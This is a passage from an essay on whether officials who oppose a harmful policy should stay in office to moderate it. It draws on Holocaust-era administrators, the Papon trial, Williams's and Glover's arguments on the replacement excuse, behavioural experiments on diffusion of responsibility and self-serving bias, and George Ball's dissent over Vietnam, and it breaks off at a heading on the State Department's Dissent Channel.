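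In the autumn of 1940 the Belgian secretaries-general refused to issue anti-Jewish decrees, saying the constitution forbade it. The Germans issued the decrees instead, and Belgian municipalities did much of the work of carrying them out, including registering Jews. In 1942 the Brussels authorities refused to hand out yellow stars, while the Antwerp police took part in that summer's round-ups. Croes reports that 63 percent of Jews survived in Brussels and 35 percent in Antwerp. The cities also differed in other ways, including in antisemitism, so the conduct of the police does not explain the whole gap. But Belgian officials had stayed in their posts in both cities, and what they agreed to do there seems to have mattered a good deal.

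The Dutch secretaries-general cooperated more closely. Van Setten, a researcher who has studied the wartime ministries, told NL Times (2023) that the general attitude was to make the best of it in the interest of the population. Each ministry had several dozen German supervisors and needed their initials for everything. The supervisors valued the Dutch officials' professional skill, and together the two groups kept out pushy and incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. The civil servants therefore achieved one of their aims, but it is much less clear that Dutch Jews gained anything from it.

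One secretary-general, Karel Frederiks of the Interior Ministry, showed what a senior official could attempt. In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use the population registers to call up Dutch men for labour in Germany. Frederiks forbade it, at some risk to himself, and threatened to resign. *Afrekening met de Nederlandse paradox in de Holocaust*, an article in the Dutch opinion magazine Wynia's Week, contrasts this with his earlier cooperation in registering the Jews. We can't know whether a similar threat in 1941 would have stopped that registration, but he evidently believed that a threat to resign might work and did not make one on behalf of the Jews.

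In Dutch, a "mayor in wartime" (*burgemeester in oorlogstijd*) still means someone who stays in a compromised post to prevent worse. Many mayors stayed, and the Germans often dismissed those who refused to help with deportations. The historian Van Meurs told Radboud University that about ninety percent of wartime administrators did little or nothing to protect Jewish citizens. Nico Wouters, who compared mayors in Belgium, the Netherlands and France, describes local governments gradually becoming tools of Nazi control as collaborationists joined them and national systems became more authoritarian.

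The Germans replaced many Dutch mayors but not all of them, so the claim can be tested directly. Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes matched wartime registration lists against a memorial book of the dead to work out how many Jews from each of 306 municipalities had survived. They then analysed the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish inhabitants. If the mayors who stayed had protected Jews, fewer should have survived where a pro-German mayor had taken over, but Croes and Tammes found no significant difference. Survival was lower, however, where more of the local policemen were pro-German.

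The study found that Jewish residents were, on average, no measurably safer under a mayor who stayed than under a Nazi replacement. It covered only 47 municipalities, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the Germans did not choose at random which mayors to replace. Still, it is about as close as anyone has come to testing the replacement argument on a large number of officials, and it does not support the mayors' case for staying. They may have had no power over the deportations, or they may have had some and not used it.

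Able officials may even have made things worse. Leander Heldring's *The Cost of State-Building* (2025) compares German municipalities on either side of Prussia's former borders. The formerly Prussian ones had more effective local governments, which collected more tax and provided better public services before and after 1933. They also deported 36 percent more Jews, allowing for the size of the local Jewish population. Before the Nazis took power, when party thugs attacked Jews without the help of local government, such attacks were no more common in the formerly Prussian municipalities. Heldring did not study officials who stayed in order to moderate, but his result makes it risky to assume that a less competent successor would do more harm.

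An occupier may also face less resistance when local officials stay. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared French municipalities close to the line between the two zones and concluded that there was less resistance where Vichy governed. If so, the officials who stayed were helping to keep order for Germany. But the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes a 2016 article that attributes the gap to strategic railways, which gave saboteurs in the German zone more to attack. On that explanation, there is little reason to think that French rule itself reduced resistance.

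### Denmark until August 1943

Denmark is the strongest case for staying. Its elected government remained in office after the invasion and cooperated on trade and public order, but it refused to pass anti-Jewish laws. The Germans deported no Jews from Denmark while that government functioned. After strikes and sabotage in 1943, the Germans demanded emergency measures that included the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused and stopped functioning on 29 August. About a month later, the Germans tried to round up the Jews. Most had received a warning, and Danes took more than 7,000 people to Sweden by boat.

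Denmark's cooperation with Germany protected its Jews for more than three years. Because the government had not made them register or driven them out of work, they were in a far better position to escape when the cooperation ended. Geography and luck also helped, since Sweden was close and willing to take them in, and a German diplomat gave warning. But Hollander points out that governments could bargain for their own Jews only because those governments were useful to Germany, and that their help indirectly prolonged the suffering of Jews elsewhere.

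### Maurice Papon in court

From May 1942 to August 1944, Maurice Papon was secretary-general of the prefecture of the Gironde, the department around Bordeaux, with authority over its police and its office for Jewish affairs. During that time, ten trains took 1,560 Jews from the area on the first stage of a journey to Auschwitz, where most of them died. After the war, Papon became chief of the Paris police and a government minister. He did not stand trial until 1997, when he was 87.

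Papon said that he had stayed to help. The news agency JTA reported that he claimed in court to have risked deportation by taking 139 Jews off the lists. According to The Independent, the trial confirmed that he had helped some Jews to escape and assisted the Resistance towards the end of the war, but less than he claimed, and at other times he had shown great zeal in the paperwork for the round-ups. Even if he did remove the 139 names, he may not have saved 139 lives, because other people may have taken their places on the trains and the police may have come back later for those he had removed.

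A panel of former Resistance members had already considered whether Papon should have left his post. The European Court of Human Rights' *Papon v. France* (2002) recounts that Papon himself asked for this court of honour in 1981. The panel accepted that he had belonged to the Resistance from January 1943, but held that he should have resigned in July 1942, when the deportations began, because no competent Resistance authority had told him to stay. Papon could point to a broadcast from London that January, in which a Free French officer urged civil servants to stay and to sabotage their work only when it harmed the nation and they could do so safely. The judges who sent him for trial ruled that the broadcast did not excuse him.

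His lawyers also wanted the trial court to ask the jury whether his resignation would have changed the system for exterminating the Jews of Bordeaux. The court refused because the answer had no legal bearing on the charges. In April 1998 it convicted him of complicity in the illegal arrest and detention of Jews on four of the transports and acquitted him of complicity in their murder. It sentenced him to ten years in prison, half of what the prosecution had requested. The European Court later found that France had wrongly denied him an appeal, but the French courts then heard the appeal and upheld the conviction.

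The verdict does not settle whether Papon's presence made things better or worse, because a criminal court needs to know only what the defendant did. Papon had told the court, in effect, that he protected some people within a government that protected many more. Hollander, who interviewed him in 2004, did not trust collaborators' testimony, so he tested the larger claim by comparing countries. He concludes in *The Banality of Judgment* that more Jews survived where senior officials stayed, but that this does not easily justify collaboration. Nor does it show what Papon achieved, since an official can work in a country where many people survived without having saved any of them.

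### The evidence a shield claim needs

Anyone who claims that officials shielded the population should first say whom they protected, and also count the people they did not. Vichy's record looks much better if one counts only French citizens. The assessment should also include harm that officials did on their own initiative, even if it became visible only later, as when a ministry compiled a register one year and the police used it for arrests the next.

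Documents from the time are far better evidence than testimony at a trial. Minutes recording a refusal, a German complaint about obstruction, or a threat to resign and the reply to it can show what officials were trying to do, and sometimes whether the occupier gave way.

Showing that staying made the difference also requires comparing places that were alike except for who held office. National death rates are too crude for this, because countries also differed in geography, occupier and population. The Dutch mayors allow a better comparison, which would be stronger if historians knew why the Germans removed some of them and not others. A single official like Papon usually has no such comparison to draw on. The most he can offer is a list of the people he helped, with proof that they survived and that nobody else was deported in their place.

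## Whether someone worse would take the place

An official can draw up such a list only afterwards. While she is still deciding whether to leave, she has to estimate what her successor would do, and she may be tempted to assume the worst, as Bernhard Lösener did when he said a party zealot would have taken his place. This is the replacement argument, which claims that whoever took my place would do more harm than I do. Governments use it about other countries, and AI companies use it about their rivals. In 2016, the British minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily sell them with fewer scruples (Falk, Neuber and Szech, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, 2019).

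The argument justifies staying only if the successor would be worse. People often say only that someone else would do the same. If so, staying changes nothing, which removes one reason to leave but gives no reason to stay.

### Estimating the benefit

The good an official does by staying is the expected harm under the likely successor minus the expected harm if the official stays. Expected harm is the average harm across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

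Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a zealot would replace her and do 100 units of harm, and a 60 percent chance that an ordinary successor would do 60. The expected harm if she leaves is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. If she would cause 55 herself, staying prevents 21 units of harm. If she assumes that the zealot would certainly replace her, she will credit herself with preventing 45, more than twice as much.

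She may also have overlooked the chance that the post would stay empty for a while or go to someone more scrupulous than she is. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of this, with 30 units of harm, a 50 percent chance of the ordinary successor and a 20 percent chance of the zealot. The expected harm if she leaves is then 59, and staying prevents only 4 units. If she has also underestimated the harm she would do by staying, and it is really 60, staying is slightly worse than leaving.

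### George the chemist

Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Williams, who thinks they do not, tells the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

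George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on even if George turns the job down. He also knows that the job would then go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster. He admits that he is offering to help partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

George's choice is simpler than most officials' because Williams stipulates that the rival will certainly get the job if George refuses. In real life George would have only the word of the older chemist, who wants him to accept.

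Williams says a utilitarian would think it obvious that George should take the job, but many of us would wonder whether that could be right at all. He appeals to the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians cannot accept this, because they hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about.

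In a companion story, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to let nineteen go if a traveller called Jim will kill one of them. Williams grants that if Jim refuses and a soldier kills all twenty, Jim could have prevented it. But he denies that Jim made it happen, because the soldier acted on his own intentions. The same is true of an official who resigns. Her successor may deport twice as many people as she did, and she gave him the opportunity, but he is the one who decided to do it.

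Williams objects that utilitarians find the answers in George's and Jim's cases obvious and leave out a consideration that matters to many people. He does not claim that George must refuse, and he allows that someone might conclude Jim should shoot. He also thinks it sensible to believe that any kind of action, however right it usually is, could have consequences so awful that one should do something else. So an official could agree with Williams and still stay because her successor would be much worse, but comparing the outcomes would not be enough to settle the question for her.

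### Glover on the effects the argument leaves out

Two years later, the philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote about a scientist in much the same position, but judged him by consequences. His 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins by pointing out that if "someone else will do it" were a good enough defence, people could defend almost any wrong, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

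Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each eating one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. By the same reasoning, an official who processes one form in a long procedure can't dismiss her part as too small to matter. But the example doesn't address cases where her replacement would have processed the form in the same way, so that the total harm would be no smaller without her.

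Glover replies that the replacement excuse covers only the weapons research and ignores the other effects of taking the job. A scientist who turns it down might do something useful instead, whereas the rival who takes it would have been less likely to choose other work for its usefulness. If the scientist accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on moral grounds, he does a little to discredit it, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thinks a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have an enormous effect, but that most people attract far less attention. A minister therefore has more reason than a junior clerk to worry about the example she sets.

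Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and plans to do as little work as he can get away with, which is close to what some moderating insiders do. Glover suspects this would harm the scientist more than he expects. Someone who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere, and disgust with himself could destroy the self-respect he needs to act morally at all.

An official can include these effects in her estimate by subtracting from the 21 units any good she would do in another job and any harm she does by lending the policy her reputation. If these total more than 21, she should leave even though her successor would be worse. Glover accepts that the balance might favour taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work.

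### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that someone else would do it anyway. Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, ten euros each to let healthy young mice die. The participants first watched a video of four mice dying in a gas chamber. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group, and if even one member took the money all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 percent took it, and no mice survived. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed all of them, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

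Every mouse in the groups died, but this is weak evidence that being in a group made people more willing to take the money. Even if they had been no more willing than people deciding alone, all eight members would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. The better evidence is that the share of people who took the money was about 13 percentage points higher in groups, and that people were more likely to take it if they thought their own choice was unlikely to decide the outcome.

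The team found the same pattern when they replaced the mice with donations of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept ten euros for themselves instead, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the groups played again, knowing how the first round had ended, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In both experiments, about 18 percent of the group members who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money.

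The participants who took the money were not preventing anything worse, so these results cannot show whether officials are right about their successors. But they suggest that people are more willing to do something wrong for their own benefit when they believe it will happen anyway. An official who wants to keep her salary should therefore be suspicious if she is convinced by the argument that someone worse would replace her.

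Social norms may limit the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments on whether people use this excuse to justify a selfish act. An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reports that participants did not use it where a social norm marked the act as immoral, but that where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. In a talk about the research, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) said that people with a clear norm behaved as if they cared only about their own conduct, and people without one as if they cared only about the outcome. The 2023 paper concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

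Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that people may ignore a norm they accept. Participants traded with one another for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only once per round, so that holding back could reduce the number of trades, 16 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. When any one trader could supply the whole market, 83 percent tried to, although people considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets.

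It is hard to say which of these findings better fits a ministry. An official who opposes a policy has a personal norm against it, but her colleagues may regard the work as lawful and normal. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, people will be most tempted to use the excuse in that situation.

### Who chooses the successor

George knows who his rival is. An official usually has to guess, but she can start by asking how the government would choose.

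Suppose three officials would cause 40, 60 and 80 units of harm in the same post, and if one left, one of the other two would take over at random. On average, the mildest prevents 30 units of harm by staying, the second makes no difference, and the harshest does 30 units more harm than her successor would. These gains and losses would cancel out for any three numbers. All three may believe they are keeping out someone worse, but they can't all be right unless the government picks successors who are harsher than the average colleague.

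Some governments do appoint zealots, as Newland feared hers would. But a leader who wants a zealot in the post, and is free to appoint one, could have dismissed the present official already. That she is still there suggests that he has not noticed her opposition, needs her skills, or cares less about the post than she thinks. If he doesn't care much about it, her successor will probably be an ordinary official. Sometimes rank decides who acts next. In 1973, the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department refused an order to dismiss a special prosecutor, and Robert Bork, who was next in rank, carried it out.

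The number of qualified people also matters. Suppose that each has a one in ten chance of accepting the job, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is about 88 percent with twenty qualified people (1 − 0.9²⁰) and about 41 percent with five. A government can therefore fill a routine post almost regardless of what its critics do, but it may have to leave a post that requires rare expertise empty or appoint someone who does the work badly.

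An official's successor may be willing to carry out a harmful policy without being zealous about it. Ziegler and colleagues also ran markets made up only of people whose earlier choices had been close to the middle of the range, and these people cancelled donations about as freely as the mixed groups did. A harmful policy may therefore continue under ordinary people who each think that someone else would do the work. This makes it more plausible that the policy would continue after an official left, but not that it would become harsher.

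Her best evidence is probably what happened when colleagues in similar posts left. She can find out who replaced them, how long it took, and whether decisions became harsher. Even an obvious zealot may make less difference than she expects, as the study of Dutch mayors suggests.

### When everyone reasons this way

In the mouse experiment, people who thought someone else in their group would take the money were right, but partly because others had thought the same. Falk and colleagues estimated that the death of eight mice troubled the average participant as much as losing about 71 euros would, yet every group let its mice die for ten euros per person. By their own standards, the participants would have been better off if everyone had refused.

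The same thing can happen in a government department. If a programme needs ten lawyers and each stays because the other nine will, the programme can go ahead even though all ten oppose it.

A common reply is to ask, "What if everyone did that?" Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, finds this less useful than it sounds because the question has to describe the act fully. It should be about only those scientists who know that someone equally qualified would take the job if they refused, not all scientists working on chemical weapons. The answer is then the same as it was for one scientist. If we ignore what other people will do, the question can lead to terrible advice. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be the only one without weapons.

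An official cannot count on her colleagues to leave with her, but her departure might lead some of them to follow. Glover calls such chain reactions spirals. In a run on a currency, for example, falling confidence leads people to stop buying it, which lowers confidence further. Resignations might work similarly if each one made the next easier and left the government with fewer people to rely on. The official should then count some of the later departures among the effects of her own. Glover admits that we often cannot tell where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow.

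A good example may achieve little where a single willing person is enough to do the harm. In another version of the charity experiment, the eight members of each group chose in turn and could see what earlier members had done. In the first round, 17 of the 30 people who went first refused the money, but only two of those 17 groups made the donation. The people who went first had estimated, on average, a 31 percent chance that everyone after them would refuse. Resignations are more likely to work when the government needs many people's cooperation and cannot easily replace them.

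### What the official has still done

If an official's estimates are right, she can show that staying did some good, but the replacement argument does not remove her responsibility for what she did. A member of a firing squad may truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his shot, but so may every other member. If that cleared them all, nobody would be responsible for killing the prisoner. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

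Some people conclude that they should have no part in a wrong even if it will go ahead without them. Glover takes this principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it, and thinks Solzhenitsyn's defiance did a great deal of good. But he objects that they sometimes keep themselves innocent in ways that harm other people. In his view, we can admire someone for being unable to bring himself to do something and still think he should have done it.

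Glover's objection is about what a person should do. An official who is right to stay is still responsible for her own acts. In the first example, she prevents 21 units of harm by staying and causes 55 herself.

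## How insiders overestimate their influence

An official who calculates that staying prevents 21 units of harm has supplied most of the numbers herself, and she may be a poor judge of her own influence. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how doubters inside the US government failed to stop a war they thought was a mistake. Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, counted himself among the doubters.

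### The effectiveness trap

Thomson thought a bureaucrat's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that makes other people listen to him. An official who objects too often risks losing it, so he is tempted to give way on today's issue in order to be effective on a later one. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It discouraged officials from speaking plainly inside the government and from resigning and speaking outside it. Thomson saw it in rich and famous men near the end of their careers as well as in the young.

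An official may have a sensible reason each time he decides to save his influence for a more important fight. But if the policy keeps getting worse, a more important fight always lies ahead, and he never finds the right moment to use that influence. It may also shrink while he waits. In *Interview I*, part of an oral history for Lyndon Johnson's presidential library, Ball (1971) recalled that his case for leaving Vietnam became less persuasive as the United States became more deeply involved, because colleagues could say it was too late.

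Thomson also described the "domestication of dissenters", in which colleagues made doubters feel at home instead of silencing them. He admits that being called his White House superior's "favorite dove" gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance. The arrangement suited everyone, since the doubter kept his position and felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given him a fair hearing.

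The White House also used doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to prominent opponents of the war and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An insider in this position may help the policy more than he restrains it.

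### What George Ball achieved

Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state until September 1966. As a lawyer, Ball had worked for the French government while it was losing its war in Indochina. He thought the United States could not win in that terrain with such a weak government in Saigon and should cut its losses. The table lists some of what he did and what followed.

| When | What Ball did | What followed |
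|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Warned President Kennedy that sending combat troops could put 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years | Kennedy called him "crazier than hell", but sent more advisers and not the combat units |
| August 1964 | Lobbied senators for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised the president to use force | Congress passed it almost unanimously |
| October 1964 to early 1965 | Challenged the whole policy in a memo of about 75 pages and argued against escalation | Sustained bombing of North Vietnam began |
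| July 1965 | Urged Johnson to seek a compromise and not to send a large army | Johnson sent the army |
| December 1965 | Argued for a pause in the bombing, alongside the defence secretary, Robert McNamara | Johnson paused it for 37 days, then resumed |
| Early summer 1966 | Tried to stop air strikes on oil depots at Haiphong | The strikes went ahead |

Johnson read Ball's memos closely enough to challenge particular pages from memory, and thanked him for disagreeing. Two or three times the president sided with Ball and told the others that they were not going to escalate. Ball says they escalated anyway a couple of weeks later. He concluded, "I think I slowed the process", and said much the same in a television interview ten years later.

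He may be right, but it's hard to tell how much of the delay was his doing. On Ball's account, Johnson never wanted to escalate and had to be dragged along, so Johnson might have refused some of these proposals even without him. McNamara also supported the bombing pause. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson wrote that everyone shared Ball's anxieties but that Ball had offered neither a convincing case nor a workable alternative. A former aide argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* that Johnson's passion for his domestic programme was the key to his decisions on Vietnam. If so, even an excellent memo about the war might have changed very little.

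Ball's dissent may even have made escalation easier. The New York Review of Books, reviewing his memoir in 1982, highlighted a note from the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, attached to one of Ball's memos. Bundy expected Johnson to want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal". The discussion could then move on to a choice between two other plans. Johnson called Ball his devil's advocate, implying that Ball was arguing against the war because someone had to. In the television interview, Ball (1981) denied that Johnson had co-opted him and said the label was a way to hide serious disagreement from the press. Ball was plainly sincere, but his colleagues could still use his dissent to reassure themselves. Thomson allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

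Ball stayed because he always had his "day in court" and believed nobody else at the top would have argued for restraint. He said he would probably have quit if Johnson had shut him out of meetings, as he did the vice president, Hubert Humphrey. But that standard only measures access, which a dissenter can keep indefinitely without changing anything.

Keeping access also meant limiting dissent. Mattox, in *Account of an unlikely return*, points out that after his warning in 1961 Ball attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy and never spoke out in that way again, for fear of becoming isolated. On this view his dissent was "too little, too late". Under Johnson he objected far more often, but he also made concessions. Ball (1971), in *Interview II*, explained that in his later memos he accepted steps the president had already taken, because he would have lost all credibility by reopening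 those decisions. When he lobbied for the Tonkin resolution, he regarded it as legal tidying-up, but after it passed he was alarmed at how much it let the president do.

The turning point came in March 1968, eighteen months after Ball had left the State Department. Shortly after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, Johnson called in a group of senior outside advisers, including Ball. Most of them had supported the war at a meeting the previous November. This time officials briefed them with unusual frankness, and Bundy, who had also left the government, told the president he now agreed with Ball. Johnson soon cut back the bombing and offered talks. Ball thought Johnson was most shaken that Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had changed his mind. Ball's earlier arguments may have helped, but Johnson changed course only after a military shock and after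 advisers who had supported the war changed their minds.

### McNamara's doubts

McNamara had much more power over the war than Ball, and he said nothing in public when he came to doubt it. In 1964 he had been horrified that Ball would put such arguments on paper. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) told the president that the chances of success were small under present conditions. He listed withdrawal as an option but recommended sending many more troops. By mid-1966 Ball sensed real anxiety in him. In 1967 McNamara privately urged Johnson to stop bombing the North and limit troop numbers. He left in February 1968 to run the World Bank, where he refused to comment on military questions. He did not publish a full account of his mistakes until his memoir *In Retrospect* in 1995.

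An official who judges himself against what the generals want can regard almost any war as restrained. McNamara could have said he was a moderating influence. Ball recalls that the armed services constantly pressed McNamara to escalate and that he kept them under considerable restraint.

Thomson suggests another reason why men like McNamara found it hard to turn back. People who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and the stake grows with each decision that follows. The same can happen with the decision to stay. If an official who has put up with three bad years for the sake of her influence concludes that she has none, she may have to admit that she wasted those years.

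### Four mistakes and the experiments on them

An insider may overrate her influence, take credit for outcomes that had other causes, lower her standards without noticing, or mistake her own interest for a duty. A few famous cases can't show how common these misjudgements are, but psychologists and economists have run experiments on them.

An official who has argued with a president for an hour may feel influential whatever he decides, because she has done what influential people do. The psychologist Ellen Langer called a related effect the illusion of control. In a 1975 study, she had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When later asked their selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

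This result has not held up well. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons found across 17 experiments with 10,825 people that choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. Langer's office workers may have just been reluctant to part with something they had picked. Ball's career is better evidence of the danger than Langer's lottery, because an official knows how hard she argued but often can't see why the decision went as it did.

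The evidence that people take too much credit for joint work is stronger. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked 37 married couples how much each partner contributed to 20 household activities. For 16 of the activities, the shares the partners claimed added up to more than 100%. People also overclaimed for bad things, such as starting arguments, so vanity cannot be the only reason. Ross and Sicoly argue that people overclaim because they remember their own contributions more easily than other people's.

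Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found that co-authors of academic articles and business students in study groups also overestimated their own contributions (*Many Hands Make Overlooked Work*, 2016). They did so more in larger groups, and less when they thought about what each of the others had done. Many people contribute to a government policy, and an official never sees most of their work. Bernhard Lösener's claim to have swayed Himmler may be an example of this overestimation.

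Standards can slip because people compare each step with the last one rather than with where they began. Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, paid people for solving problems over three rounds and let them report their own scores. For some, the pay per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 to $2.50. Others could earn money only in the last round, also at $2.50 per problem. About 60 percent of the first group cheated in that round, compared with about 30 percent of the second.

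But Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in four experiments on bribery, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). People were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through smaller bribes. In both sets of experiments people were cheating for their own gain, whereas a moderating insider makes concessions for what she believes is a good cause. That might make it easier for her to be corrupted gradually, since she has a respectable reason for each concession.

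People can also mistake what suits them for what is right. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was seeking $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle.

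The students had a financial reason to be accurate, so they were probably not just posturing. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Members of the same team had found a similar gap in an earlier experiment with this case. They later asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts were comparable to their own, and each group tended to pick districts whose salaries suited its side. An official knows her role before she reads the file. She also has a salary and a career to protect, and may sincerely conclude that the country needs her to stay in her post.

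Ball had interests of this kind, though not all of them were selfish. He spent no more than a tenth of his time on Vietnam, and he was fairly free to shape policy towards Europe, which he thought mattered more. The New York Review's critic also thought that Ball kept quiet when he left because a man can protest as an insider only once, and Ball wanted to remain an insider.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a ministry. Most of the experiments involved small sums and people with no experience of the task, whereas officials know their subject and have rivals ready to point out their mistakes. But the students in the lawsuit experiment could eventually compare their guesses with the judge's award, while an official may never learn what would have happened without her. The results are also averages, so they can't show that any particular official is deceiving herself, though they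 do give her a reason not to rely on her own impression of how much influence she has.

### Officials who kept their judgement

Some insiders, like Helmuth James von Moltke, stayed for years and still kept their judgement. Luban's idea that open objection helps to preserve judgement also fits Ball, who wrote to Johnson every few weeks and whose view of the war in 1966 was essentially the one he had given Kennedy in 1961. He was right that the United States could not win, though he also made mistakes. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he warned that sustained bombing would more than likely bring war with China, which never came.

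Regularly objecting to a policy may help an official judge the policy more than it helps her judge her own influence. George Ball could be right about Vietnam for five years and still overrate what his arguments achieved. Objecting may even encourage this mistake, because dissenters remember how much effort they put in.

Luban also cites research on how a determined minority can sway a group. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, two actors in a group of six kept calling blue slides green, and the other four people agreed with them in about 8 percent of their answers. That effect is small, and it took two dissenters to produce it, while Ball says he had no ally in the top councils.

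Self-deception can also lead people to leave. An official may overrate the effect of her resignation, just as she might overrate her memos, or mistake exhaustion for principle. She may also care more about clean hands than about the people her work affects. In the Washington Post's *Can Dr. Birx and Dr. Fauci Serve President Trump in Good Conscience?* (2020), a former White House official argues that government doctors should stay on during the pandemic. The official knows Thomson's essay and warns of the trap, but adds that a dramatic exit "might feel good, momentarily" and do little else. The article's evidence for staying is thin too. It credits Anthony Fauci with helping to talk Trump out of reopening the country by Easter, based on "at least one account".

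Ball may have made the opposite mistake, underestimating the effect his resignation would have had. He wrote in his memoir that it would have been "a one-day wonder" at most, but the New York Review's critic did not believe him. Ball thought that one voice mattered a good deal inside the government and hardly at all outside it. He may have been right, but the belief was also convenient for a man who wanted to stay.

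### Three checks

Knowing about these biases is probably not enough to overcome them. In a later experiment with the motorcycle case, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found that telling people about the bias did little good. But when they asked people to list the weaknesses in their own side's case, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. An insider could do something similar by regularly writing down the strongest argument that her presence makes no difference.

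A dated record would make that easier for her. Before each decision she would note what she expected to happen, what she was asking for and who else wanted the same thing. Afterwards she would add what changed. She should return to the entry a few months later to see whether the change lasted, since the refusals Ball won from Johnson held for only about two weeks. She should also record what she did to support the policy she opposed. Ball would have to include the senators he lobbied in 1964, and Thomson would have to include the pamphlet.

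She should also decide in advance what would count as failure. She might resolve to leave if none of the changes she had fought for was still in force at the end of the year. The test should be one she could plausibly fail, so continued invitations to meetings are a poor choice. The undated resignation letter that Eliot Cohen recommended makes it easier to leave, but she still needs to know when to submit it.

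Finally, someone outside the institution should read the official's record. This should not be a colleague, who faces the same choice, or anyone who depends on her salary. The reader should ask whether each success would have happened anyway. An official who handles classified material may have to find a reader with the right clearance or leave out the details. Written dissent can also leak. Ball made only about five copies of his 1964 memo, yet a newspaper columnist soon learned that it existed. The outsider will not know for certain what would have happened without her either, but he can tell her if she is now staying for a result she once called failure.

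## Formal dissent channels inside governments

George Ball could argue with the president in person. Most officials can't, but some governments give them a formal channel for objecting. If the channel works, the case for staying is stronger, because even a junior official can reach the people in charge. If it doesn't, using it may only leave her feeling that she has done what she could. The State Department's Dissent Channel is the oldest in the US government.

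### How the Dissent Channel works

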